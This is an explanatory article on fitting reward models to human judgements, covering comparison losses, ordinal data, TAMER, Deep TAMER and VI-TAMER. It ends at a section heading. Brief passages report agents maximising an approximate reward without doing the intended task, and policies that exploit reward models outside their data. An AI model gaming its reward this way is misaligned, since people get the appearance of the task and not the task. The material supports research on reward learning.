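# Learning reward functions from human ratings, and how this compares with learning from rankings

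## How a reward function is learned from ratings, comparisons and rankings

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, takes an action, receives a number that scores it, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher numbers. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. A programmer can often write that rule in a line or two for a video game, but nobody knows how to write it for many other tasks, so researchers fit it to people's judgements instead. Someone watches recordings of the agent and rates each one or picks the better of two, and a reward model learns to predict those judgements for behaviour that nobody has watched. Chatbot developers use the same technique, with texts in place of recordings.

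Ratings and comparisons carry different information, and a training procedure can use a rating in more than one way. It can treat 4 out of 5 as a quantity that is exactly twice 2 out of 5, as a label for a group of similar items, or only as evidence that the item is better than those rated lower. Much of the research on learning from ratings concerns which of these interpretations to use.

### States, actions, rewards and returns

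Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat that tries to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, for example "on below 70°F, otherwise off"; more generally, a policy gives each action a probability in each state. The reward is +1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The thermostat's actions affect the temperature, but it cannot change the physics that determines how fast the room warms or cools.

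The agent's goal is a high return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the room is at 65°F and the heater adds one degree per step. The first reward arrives three steps later, at 68°F. With γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, at the start, so turning the heater on is the better action. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. It is 0 whether the heater is on or off, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. An agent with γ = 0 is myopic, and it can succeed only if the immediate reward at every step favors the right action.

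### Why people learn reward functions from judgements

A thermostat's reward takes one line of code, but the reward for some tasks is hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, but it is unclear which function. A designer can write a rough approximation, but the agent will maximise that approximation, often without doing the task.

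Experts have trouble with this even in simpler settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing reward functions under controlled conditions. The experts tended to judge each state and action separately. But the agent maximises the sum of the rewards, so rewards that look sensible at each step can together specify the wrong task. The experts also tuned their reward functions to the particular learning algorithm they were using. A person who gives live approval to single actions judges them separately in much the same way, so learning the reward from people does not by itself remove the problem.

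Learning a reward function from comparisons removes the need to write one by hand. Christiano and colleagues wanted agents to learn tasks that people can recognise but perhaps not demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Their system runs three processes at the same time. The agent acts and updates its policy to maximise the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asks a person to compare them. It also fits the reward model to all the comparisons so far. The people were contractors who had a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They took three to five seconds over an average pair, and the experiments with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Scoring every step would have taken them far too long, because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The reward model predicts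 the reward for the steps that no one judges, so its errors matter as much as the judgements.

### What each kind of judgement can express

The most immediate kind of feedback is a live signal, where a person watches the agent act and presses a button to approve or disapprove. TAMER, a framework from 2008–2009, uses a reward model that predicts these signals. The timing of a press indicates which state and action the person is judging, which a judgement of a whole clip can't do. But a signal that is only positive or negative doesn't record how strongly the person approves or disapproves.

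A rating is a judgement of one clip or text on its own. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale for chatbot answers, from "very poor: incorrect or unhelpful" to "excellent: correct, clear, and notably helpful". These labels describe absolute quality, which a pairwise preference does not. White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that someone who only compares clips cannot say "A is better than B, but they're both bad!" Christiano and colleagues did let people mark two clips as "equally good", but clips marked this way may both be good or both be bad. An agent that learns only from comparisons may therefore improve steadily with no indication of how far it is from what the person wants.

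A preference also conveys little information, at most one bit, because it has only two possible answers. White and colleagues stress this limit, as do Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) in the later *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. A five-point rating can convey up to 2.3 bits, if people use all five points equally often. Ordering several items at once can convey even more. Three items have six possible orders (2.6 bits) and nine items have 362,880 (about 18 bits), though sorting nine items is much more work than picking one of two. Comparisons can also distinguish between clips that received the same rating, an advantage that b
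its do not capture, because a person who sees the two clips side by side may clearly prefer one.

Some interfaces combine ratings and comparisons by asking how much better one item is than the other, from "negligibly" to "significantly". The person picks a point on a scale, as in a rating, but the resulting graded preference describes the difference between the two items, not whether either is good.

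Whether people use these formats accurately is a separate question from what the formats allow. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 online workers each. Half-way between guessing and measuring, the tasks included estimating ages from photographs, distances between cities and the relevance of search results. Each worker received either a version that asked for numbers or a version that showed the questions in pairs and asked which answer was larger. The researchers then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors in both. Direct comparison did better in all seven tasks. For city distances the error rate was 17%, against 46% for comparisons derived from numbers; for ages it was 13% against 17%. (In two tasks without a right answer, they counted disagreements between workers.)

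This is surprising if one thinks of a comparison as a rating with some information thrown away. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two things by first scoring each of them. Comparison was also faster, taking 31 seconds against 70 for ages and 84 against 305 for distances. These times are for whole tasks, and pairing the questions probably halved the number of answers, which alone could explain the difference for ages but not for distances. In their theoretical analysis, neither format is better in general. The estimation error shrinks at the same rate in both as data accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy each one is for the task. They suggest a small trial on items with known answers, which is harder to do for the quality of a robot's backflip because there are no known answers.

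### The three standard losses

Training a reward model means minimizing a loss, which measures how badly the model's predictions fit the judgements. The return that the model predicts for clip *i*, written $\hat G_i$, is the sum of its predicted rewards over the clip. For text, the model usually produces one score for the whole text, which is used in place of the return.

The simplest option is a regression loss. With *N* clips and a rating $c_i$ for each, the mean squared error is

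$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat G_i - c_i\right)^2$$

The squared-error loss is zero only when every prediction equals its rating. Squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight, so one error of 8 adds as much to the loss as 64 errors of 1.

For pairwise preferences the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the chance that a person prefers clip *i* to clip *j*:

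$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\hat G_i}}{e^{\hat G_i}+e^{\hat G_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat G_i-\hat G_j)}}$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' points predicts who will win. The loss for a single preference is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

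$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

The loss is large when the model confidently makes a wrong prediction and almost zero when it confidently makes a right one. When a person marks two clips as equally good, Christiano and colleagues count the judgement as half a preference each way, which pulls the two scores together. They drop pairs that the person cannot compare. They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, since someone may press the wrong button however large the difference between the clips.

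The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes no probability. Preferences therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale, which is why they can't express "both are bad". Christiano and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the learned rewards to an average of zero.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to longer lists. It describes a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best item, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For three clips in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, the probability is

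$$P(a \succ b \succ c) = \frac{e^{\hat G_a}}{e^{\hat G_a}+e^{\hat G_b}+e^{\hat G_c}} \times \frac{e^{\hat G_b}}{e^{\hat G_b}+e^{\hat G_c}}$$

and the loss is again the negative logarithm. With two clips the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

An alternative is to split a ranking of *K* items into its *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to each. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with four to nine answers per prompt. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both approaches find the true reward function with enough data, provided that function is linear in known features and people's rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model. Keeping the ranking whole gives estimates with less random variation.

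In practice the gain is less clear. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) had an AI model rank images of a simulated robot arm, three, four or five at a time, and trained reward models both ways. In each of three tasks, Plackett–Luce was competitive with or better than the other methods for at least one ranking size. However, choosing the best of three sizes after seeing the results favours Plackett–Luce, and the split-up rankings also performed well.

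### The judgement and the loss are separate choices

Ratings don't have to be paired with regression, or preferences with Bradley–Terry, though both pairings are natural. The distinction that matters here is between ordinal data, which give only an order, and cardinal data, which also give the sizes of the gaps. *A method for ordinal outcomes* quotes the psychologist S. S. Stevens's definition, under which any transformation that preserves the order leaves an ordinal scale intact, so grades of 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 2 and 50. The same article describes an injury scale on which the step from level 1 to level 2 may be a much greater change in severity than the step from 9 to 10.

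Ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" are ordinal, but coding them as 0, 1 and 2 and doing arithmetic with the codes treats them as cardinal, with equal steps between them. This is routine in the social sciences, but according to earlier work cited in *Logistic Multidimensional Data Analysis for Ordinal Response Variables*, it can distort the size of effects, produce false positives and even reverse the difference between two groups. A reward model with a squared-error loss on ratings also assumes equal steps.

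There are at least two ways to avoid it. One is to treat the ratings as classes. White and colleagues do this with a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the class that the person chose. Another is to use only the order of the ratings, as Kharyal and colleagues do with a loss that compares the ranks of the predicted returns with the ratings. Chatbot developers often avoid it more crudely, by turning ratings into preferences. Lambert describes how the UltraFeedback team paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. This discards both the absolute level of the ratings and the size of the gap between them.

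Others have tried to keep some of the gap. For Llama 2, Meta added a margin to the Bradley–Terry loss, so that the better answer had to lead by more when people had called it "significantly better" than when they had called it "slightly better". Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing benefits at larger scale. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that such margins (3, 2, 1 and 0 in one version) are guesses, with no account of how people choose between the grades. They propose ordinal regression, a statistical method in which a hidden continuous score determines the grade and the cut-off points between grades are themselves learned:

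$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\zeta_k - s)}}$$

Here *s* is the model's score, in this case the difference between two answers' rewards, and $\zeta_k$ is the cut-off above grade *k*. If people reserve the top grade for very large differences, the top cut-off moves up. On new data, the model's predictions were within one grade of the person's answer about 85% of the time. The method learns one set of cut-offs for all of the data, so it depends on everyone using roughly the same ones.

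### Three clips and two models

A small example shows how much the losses can differ. A person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, and two reward models predict each clip's return.

| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 | Clip 3 | Mean squared error | Pairs in the right order | Bradley–Terry loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0 | 1 | 2 | | | |
| Model A | 1 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 3 of 3 | 0.10 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 1 of 3 | 0.73 |

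Model A orders every pair correctly, but its squared errors are 1, 1 and 64, for a mean of 22. Model B ranks the worst clip first and gets two of the three pairs wrong, but its mean squared error is only 0.74 because all its predictions are near the middle of the scale. B is better by a factor of 30 under the regression loss. A is better by a factor of seven under the Bradley–Terry loss, and it also has the lower Plackett–Luce loss (0.31 against 1.90 for B).

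A is the better choice for training an agent. Maximising B's reward would push an agent towards behaviour like clip 1, which the person liked least. B also does worse than predicting 1 for every clip, which gives a lower mean squared error (0.67) and a lower Bradley–Terry loss (0.69). A's error comes mostly from the scale of its predictions. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best, and neither does adding a constant if all episodes have the same length. Multiplying A's predictions by 0.185 and adding 0.2 gives 0.38, 0.57 and 2.05, which reduces the mean squared error to 0.11, while no such adjustment brings B's error below 0.67.

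Regression is less misleading when its error is small. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that a small mean squared error limits how often a model can put pairs in the wrong order. In this example, any model with a mean squared error below one sixth orders every pair correctly. At or above that figure, a model can get pairs wrong, and noisy ratings or too little data may well push the error that high. A low loss of either kind is also measured only on the clips in the data set. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows that a reward model can have a low error on the data and still produce a poor policy, mainly because the agent moves on to behaviour that the data do not cover.

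Model A also predicts that clip 3 is 8 points above clip 2, while clip 2 is only 1 point above clip 1. The sizes of these gaps barely affect a ranking loss. If A had predicted 80 for clip 3, its Bradley–Terry loss would hardly have changed. But the gaps can determine what the agent does. Suppose one policy always produces behaviour like clip 2, and another produces clip 3 half the time and clip 1 the other half. Under A, the safe policy earns 2 and the gamble earns 5.5 on average, so the agent chooses the gamble. A model that predicted 0, 9 and 10 would also order every pair correctly, but the safe policy would earn 9 and the gamble 5. If the ratings themselves are treated as numbers, both policies earn 1. If A's gaps were accurate, the person would accept a good deal of failure for a chance of clip 3, but nobody asked the person about that trade-off.

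In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove this result more generally for language models. They show that no training method that uses only which-is-better comparisons can always find the model its developer would most prefer, because such data do not show whether fixing a medical error on one prompt is worth slightly worse style on two others. Bradley–Terry can in principle recover the size of these gaps from how often people choose each option, but nearly everyone will prefer an answer without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone will prefer one without dangerous medical advice, so the two improvements look equally large. They argue that ordinary ratings don't solve this either, since 1 out of 5 is not meaningfully five times worse than 5 out of 5.

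Their solution is to ask people how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and to fit the difference between the two rewards to that amount using squared error. This is regression on a comparison, the reverse of turning ratings into preferences. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took people roughly 6–10% longer than plain comparisons. On new data, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on the choices alone. This is some evidence that the amounts are more than noise, though a model trained on dollar amounts has an advantage in predicting them. The payments were also hypothetical, so the stated amounts may differ from what people would actually pay.

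## TAMER: training an agent with live approval and disapproval

The most direct way to use live feedback is to treat it as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Several groups tried this in the early 2000s. TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", instead learns to predict the person's signals and picks the action with the highest predicted signal. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin introduced it in 2008.

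### Earlier systems

Cobot, a software agent in the text-based online world LambdaMOO, was one of the first agents to learn from live feedback (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, *Cobot*). Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions, such as introducing two users, changing the subject or staying silent. Users could reward or punish it by typing a command or, more weakly, by hugging or spanking it. The learning algorithm credited each signal to Cobot's latest action and, to a smaller extent, to the actions before it.

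Over five months in 2000, Cobot took 63,123 actions and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users. Most users soon lost interest (218 gave 20 or fewer rewards or punishments), but one gave 594, and Cobot learned to choose that user's favourite word game 99% of the time. The average reward still fell over the five months, which Isbell and colleagues attribute to people's tastes drifting and satisfied users no longer giving feedback. They conclude that average reward is a poor measure of success when the reward comes from people. Maximising it is also awkward, because an agent that pleases its users may receive fewer rewards than one that still needs training.

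In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) had people train a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen. The agent maximised the sum of the human signals and the task's own reward. People used the signals to encourage future actions as well as to comment on past ones. Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, report that 15 of the 18 participants rewarded an empty bowl or tray in front of the robot before it had ever touched one. An algorithm that treats every signal as feedback on the last action will misinterpret these rewards. Thomaz and Breazeal added a way for people to give guidance, and the robot learned better in a second study.

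These systems gave future rewards less weight than usual. The discount factor is rarely below 0.9 when a programmer writes the reward function. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports discount factors of 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for the kitchen robot, and TAMER sets its discount factor to 0.

The justification is that the trainer is already thinking ahead. Knox, Fasel and Stone give the example of a checkers move that loses no pieces at once but will lead to trouble later. A programmed reward might be zero until the end of the game, and the agent would then have to work out which move caused the loss. A human trainer can disapprove of the move as soon as the agent makes it. If the signal already reflects the long-term consequences, the agent only needs to predict the next signal instead of adding up future ones. This is a supervised learning problem,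 like predicting a house's price from its floor area.

### The algorithm

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, write *H*(*s*, *a*) for the signal the trainer would give to action *a* in state *s*, and $\hat H$ for the agent's model of it. The model can take many forms, but theirs is linear: it describes the state and action by a list of numbers, or features, *f*, and adds them up with learned weights *w*. At each time step the agent does the following:

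1. Add up the trainer's signals since the previous step. Call the total *h*.
2. If *h* is not zero, compute the error, which is *h* minus the model's prediction for the previous state and action.
3. Change the weights to reduce this error: $w \leftarrow w + \alpha \times \text{error} \times f$, where α is a small step size.
4. Look at the new state, predict the signal for every available action and choose the action with the highest prediction.
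5. Take that action, store its features and wait for the next step.

In Tetris, an action is the final placement of a falling piece, and the features measure how the placement changes the board. Suppose the only two features are the number of new holes and the rise in the tallest column. Both weights start at zero, so the model predicts 0 for every placement. The agent places a piece that creates two holes and raises the tallest column by one, and the trainer presses the key for disapproval once, so *h* = −1 and the error is −1. With a step size of 0.01, the weight for holes becomes −0.02 and the weight for height becomes −0.01. The model now predicts −0.05 for the same placement and −0.01 for one that raises the tallest column by one without creating holes, so the agent will prefer the second placement next time.

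Step 2 skips the update when the trainer is silent. Knox and Stone explain that a silent trainer may not be paying attention, or may have stopped giving feedback because the agent already behaves well, as Cobot's users did. If silence counted as a score of zero, the model's predicted approval for good actions would gradually fall toward zero. However, skipping these updates leaves the trainer no way to express "neither good nor bad". *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), describes TAMER's signal as −1, 0 or +1, with 0 as neutral feedback, but the 2009 algorithm treats zero as missing data.

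Step 4 is greedy, meaning the agent never tries a lower-scoring action just to see what happens. Most reinforcement learning agents need some random exploration, or they may never discover a better action. In TAMER, the trainer can make the agent explore by repeatedly disapproving of an action, which lowers its predicted score until another action scores higher and the agent tries that one. Knox and Stone warn that this fails if the trainer doesn't know about some of the good actions.

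TAMER requires only small changes to ordinary reinforcement learning code. In online instructions, Knox and Stone start from Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns how much total reward to expect after each action. They set the discount factor to 0, replace the reward with the human signal, skip the update when there is no signal, and choose actions greedily. They also remove the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier actions, and suggest a step size of 0.01 or less.

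### Spreading a late key press over recent actions

This version works when the trainer has time to judge each action before the next one. It worked for Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second. But in Mountain Car, a common test simulation, the agent acts about every 150 milliseconds, so it has taken several more actions by the time the trainer responds with a key press.

Knox and Stone assume that each press refers to one earlier action, and they use a distribution of reaction times to estimate how likely each action is to be the one. One option is a gamma distribution, a curve that rises quickly and then falls more slowly. They fitted it to a 1984 psychology experiment in which people searched a display and pressed a button. For Mountain Car they used a simpler uniform distribution, which treats all delays from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds as equally likely and rules out any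 others.

The credit for an action is the share of the distribution that falls within the time when the action was on the screen. Suppose the trainer presses the key for approval just as a 150-millisecond step ends:

| When the action was on the screen | Overlap with the 0.2–0.6 second window | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 seconds before the press | none | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 seconds before | 0.10 seconds | 0.25 |
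| 0.30–0.45 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 seconds before | 0.15 seconds | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The latest action gets none, because nobody could have reacted to it yet. The model makes one prediction for the weighted mixture of the actions. If it predicts 0.4 for the second action in the table and 0 for the two older ones, the prediction for the mixture is 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1. With *h* = 1, the error is 0.9, and each action's features affect the weights in proportion to its credit.

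This always gives some credit to actions that the trainer did not mean. Over many presses the mistakes should partly cancel out, because a good action is usually somewhere in the window when the trainer approves, while the actions around it vary. But the method can't handle feedback about the future, like the rewards for the empty bowls. Knox and Stone instead asked the Mountain Car trainers not to reward an expected action before it happened.

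### Tetris and Mountain Car

Nine people trained Tetris agents, five who knew artificial intelligence well and four with no background in computer science. The instructions for the first group offered a prize to whoever trained the best player. The trainers pressed "p" for positive feedback and "n" for negative, and could press several times for emphasis. They knew nothing about the agent's features or how it learned. Each person practised for two runs, and Knox and Stone report results from the third.

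By the third game, the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game. The 2009 paper compares this with published results for agents that learned without a trainer:

| Method | Lines per game at game 3 | Peak lines per game | Games needed to reach the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
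| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

TAMER was far ahead of the other methods after three games, but the genetic algorithm's best result was eventually almost 9,000 times higher than TAMER's. The genetic algorithm showed no improvement in its first 500 games. A Sarsa agent that Knox and Stone trained themselves cleared only about 30 lines per game after hundreds of games. Because of the practice runs, TAMER's human trainers put in slightly more than three games of effort, but the agent started from scratch each time.

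Most trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game, because they didn't think they could make the agent any better. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), the first paper on the method, suggests two explanations for this ceiling. One is the learning procedure, since small updates with a constant step size had repeatedly failed in Tetris before. The other is that the agent's features may be good enough to describe an excellent policy but not to predict the trainer's signals. In that case the agent falls short because it has to predict the values of those signals, when playing well only requires choosing good moves.

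In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it has enough momentum to reach the top of one. Nineteen people each trained three agents to do this as fast as possible, with 20 attempts per agent. Before training, they drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of a good strategy. Knox and Stone treated each person's first agent as practice.

The researchers compared TAMER agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for the best total result over three attempts and the other for the best total over 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout and better than the second for the first five attempts, after which they and the second version were about equal. TAMER's advantage was smaller than in Tetris, but the test was stricter because the researchers had tuned Sarsa's settings over at least 50 rounds of search,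 and those trial runs don't count towards its 20 attempts.

Performance depended heavily on the trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while those with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Some of this spread must be luck, since Knox and Stone chose the best and worst trainers from the same results. The four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or marginally better, so technical knowledge doesn't explain the spread.

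### Why order is enough for a myopic agent

TAMER fits its model by regression, but Knox and Stone don't expect the predictions to match the trainer's signals. With so few signals and such a small step size, the predictions won't move far enough. In the Tetris example, one press of "n" moved the prediction from 0 to −0.05, and even 20 presses for the same placement would only bring it to −0.64. What they ask for is that, for any two actions in the same state,

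$$\hat H(s,a_1) > \hat H(s,a_2) \iff H(s,a_1) > H(s,a_2)$$

The model should put the actions in the same order as the trainer would. This is enough because the agent uses the predictions only to find the action with the largest one. Doubling every prediction, or adding 7 to all of them in one state and subtracting 3 from all of them in another, leaves every choice unchanged. The agent doesn't even need the full order, only the best action ranked first. In practice the requirement is looser still, because Knox and colleagues observe that trainers rarely have one exact policy in mind and will accept any of several that are good enough.

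The sizes of the gaps mattered in the earlier example of three clips because the agent had to weigh a safe policy against a gamble. A myopic TAMER agent leaves it to the trainer to weigh outcomes and add up scores from different states. An agent that adds up the scores itself needs more than the order of the actions within each state, and VI-TAMER, a later far-sighted version, has to deal with this difficulty.

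Comparing actions only within a state also makes the trainer's task much easier. Knox and colleagues tried a model that scored states without considering actions, and the agent learned almost nothing. To teach a policy this way, the trainer would have to give signals that rank all the states correctly, and even a simple task can have a huge number of states. If the model scores actions, the trainer only has to make the right action score highest in each state.

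But regression doesn't guarantee the right order. Take a linear model with one feature, one weight and no constant term. In the same state, one action has a feature value of 1 and receives −3, while another has a feature value of 2 and receives −2. The trainer dislikes both, but the second is better. The weight with the smallest squared error is −1.4, which gives predictions of −1.4 and −2.8, so the agent chooses the worse action. Any positive weight would order the actions correctly, but would fit the ratings less well. A weight of 0.5, for example, has a total squared error of 21.25, against 3.2 for −1.4. The model needs a negative weight to predict negative ratings and a positive weight to order the actions correctly, so it can't do both. This is an extreme case, and a constant term would fix it, but a model with too few features can make the same kind of mistake less obviously. This is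 one way Knox and Stone's second explanation for the ceiling in Tetris could be true.

The size of the signals also affects how actions are ranked when feedback for the same action varies. If an action receives +3 once and −1 twice, the average is positive. If the trainer had pressed "p" once instead of three times, it would be negative. The number of presses may not measure how good the action was. Knox and Stone advised their Tetris trainers to reward the agent heavily when it finally did something they wanted but hadn't been seeing. A trainer who follows this advice presses more because the behaviour is rare, but regression fits the extra presses as higher quality. Trainers' standards may also rise as the agent improves, a problem that a later method called COACH addresses.

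A ranking loss would not need exact numbers, but it isn't obvious how to apply one here. The order condition concerns pairs of judgements about different actions in the same state. There are few such pairs, because the trainer judges one action at a time and, in a game like Tetris, the same board rarely comes up twice. Pairing judgements from different states would require the trainer's "good" to mean the same thing in every state. Neither of the first two TAMER papers tests a ranking loss.

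### From chosen features to pixels

The early experiments were all in simulation. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* (Knox, Stone and Breazeal, 2013) then applied TAMER to a wheeled robot called Nexi. Knox, who did all the training, used a handheld remote to teach it five behaviours, including following an object, keeping a conversational distance from it and turning away. He changed only his feedback and the way he moved the object from one behaviour to the next. The model, again a form of regression, averaged the signals for the most similar earlier situations and shrank them towards zero when the match was poor, so that a few early punishments would not rule out an action completely. Most failed sessions happened because Knox and the robot had different information. For example, the cameras sometimes lost track of the object without his noticing, so he judged the robot's response as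 if it still had the object's position.

Nexi's model used only two features, the distance and the angle to the object. Choosing useful features by hand is much harder when the agent's input is an image. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network and tested it on the Atari game Bowling. The player positions a character, rolls the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The maximum score is 270, and several recent deep reinforcement learning methods had reached only 35 to 70 after training for days.

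The input was the two latest screen images, or 51,200 numbers. A network that takes this many inputs has too many parameters to learn from a few minutes of key presses, so Warnell and colleagues trained part of it in advance. Using images from random play, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each input and learns to reconstruct it from the compressed version, which here had 100 numbers. During the session with the trainer, the compressing part stayed fixed and the agent learned only a small network on top of it, with two layers of 16 units and one output for each of the game's four actions.

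Unlike the original TAMER agent, which learned from each signal once, Deep TAMER also reused feedback. It stored every signal with the actions the signal might refer to, and learned from these stored examples every 10 time steps. Trainers gave a signal about every 25 steps, so most updates came from old feedback. A 15-minute session produced roughly 1,000 signals.

The loss changed too. For each recent action, it is

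$$\text{credit} \times \left(\hat H(s,a) - h\right)^2$$

In the Mountain Car example, the original method compared the signal with one prediction for the mixture of three actions. One action could have a prediction above 1 and another below, as long as the prediction for the mixture was 1. Deep TAMER instead moves each action's prediction towards 1, giving more weight to actions with more credit. Warnell and colleagues thought this was closer to what trainers mean, since a signal usually refers to a single action. Deep TAMER still uses regression, and the agent still chooses the action with the highest prediction.

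Nine people each played two games, practised training for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes. On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after seven minutes. After 15 minutes they also passed the score of a professional game tester from an earlier study. Six of the nine agents played better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well. Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents didn't learn to play usefully. Neither did two standard deep reinforcement learning methods in the same 15 minutes.

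This shows that people can train an agent to do a task better than they can, because recognizing a good roll is easier than making one. Imitating their play would not easily achieve this. However, the trainers had practiced for only two games, so they were not hard to beat, and the 15 minutes don't include preparing the autoencoder. The researchers tested only one game. They also changed the network, the loss and the reuse of feedback all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each change contributed.

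The speed was an advantage over learning from comparisons. Warnell and colleagues point out that Christiano and colleagues' system needed around 10 million simulator steps while people compared clips, whereas their own agent learned in real time from thousands of steps and could run on a laptop. A physical robot cannot easily take 10 million steps. But a live trainer has to watch the agent continuously instead of judging short clips. Zhang and colleagues describe a follow-up, DQN-TAMER, that trains a Deep TAMER agent alongside an ordinary reinforcement learning agent and averages their policies, so that the game's score can also contribute.

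In a smaller experiment, Warnell and colleagues tested the assumption about reaction times by comparing the gamma distribution from the 2009 paper with a uniform one that extended to 4 seconds. The uniform one worked better. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result. The gamma distribution gives less than 2% of its credit to actions that far back, while the uniform one gives them about half. At 20 steps per second, though, the wider window covers about 76 actions, and the agent learns the same score for all of them, including those that didn't affect the result.

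The trainers were therefore judging results more than actions. TAMER assumes that a person evaluates an action by thinking ahead to its consequences, but people may prefer to wait for the consequences when they can. In bowling, the wait is short enough for a wider window to cover it. When the result comes minutes later, the agent needs another way to connect it to the actions that caused it.

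## VI-TAMER: what happens when human approval is added up over time

Because a TAMER agent is myopic, the trainer has to teach it each step of a route. The agent doesn't learn the goal of the route, so if something later blocks the way, it can't tell from the reward model which detour is better. An agent that adds up future rewards could avoid this. The trainer might only need to reward it for reaching the goal, and the agent could plan its own way there, perhaps a shorter one than the trainer had in mind.

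*Learning Non-Myopically from Human-Generated Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2013) introduced VI-TAMER, the first algorithm to learn successfully from live human signals while giving substantial weight to future reward. A longer article by Knox and Stone covers the full set of experiments.

### Planning with a model of the trainer

"VI" stands for value iteration, a standard planning method. VI-TAMER keeps TAMER's reward model $\hat H(s,a)$, which it still fits to the trainer's signals by regression, and uses its predictions as rewards. In parallel, it estimates *V*(*s*), the largest discounted sum of predicted approval that the agent can collect from state *s* onwards:

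$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\left[\hat H(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')\right]$$

Here *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s*′. The agent has to know these probabilities in advance. Each update passes value back by one step. If the trainer rewards arrival at the goal, the cell next to the goal gains value first, then the cell before that, and so on back to the start. The agent takes the action with the highest value in the brackets.

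In the experiments, the program updated every state once every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times during each 800-millisecond step. The plan therefore lagged behind the trainer's latest signals by a few steps at most. With γ = 0 the second term disappears and the agent behaves like TAMER, so Knox and Stone could compare discount factors without changing anything else. However, the 2009 version of TAMER skipped the update when the trainer was silent, while VI-TAMER counted a step without feedback as a reward of 0.

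### Positive circuits

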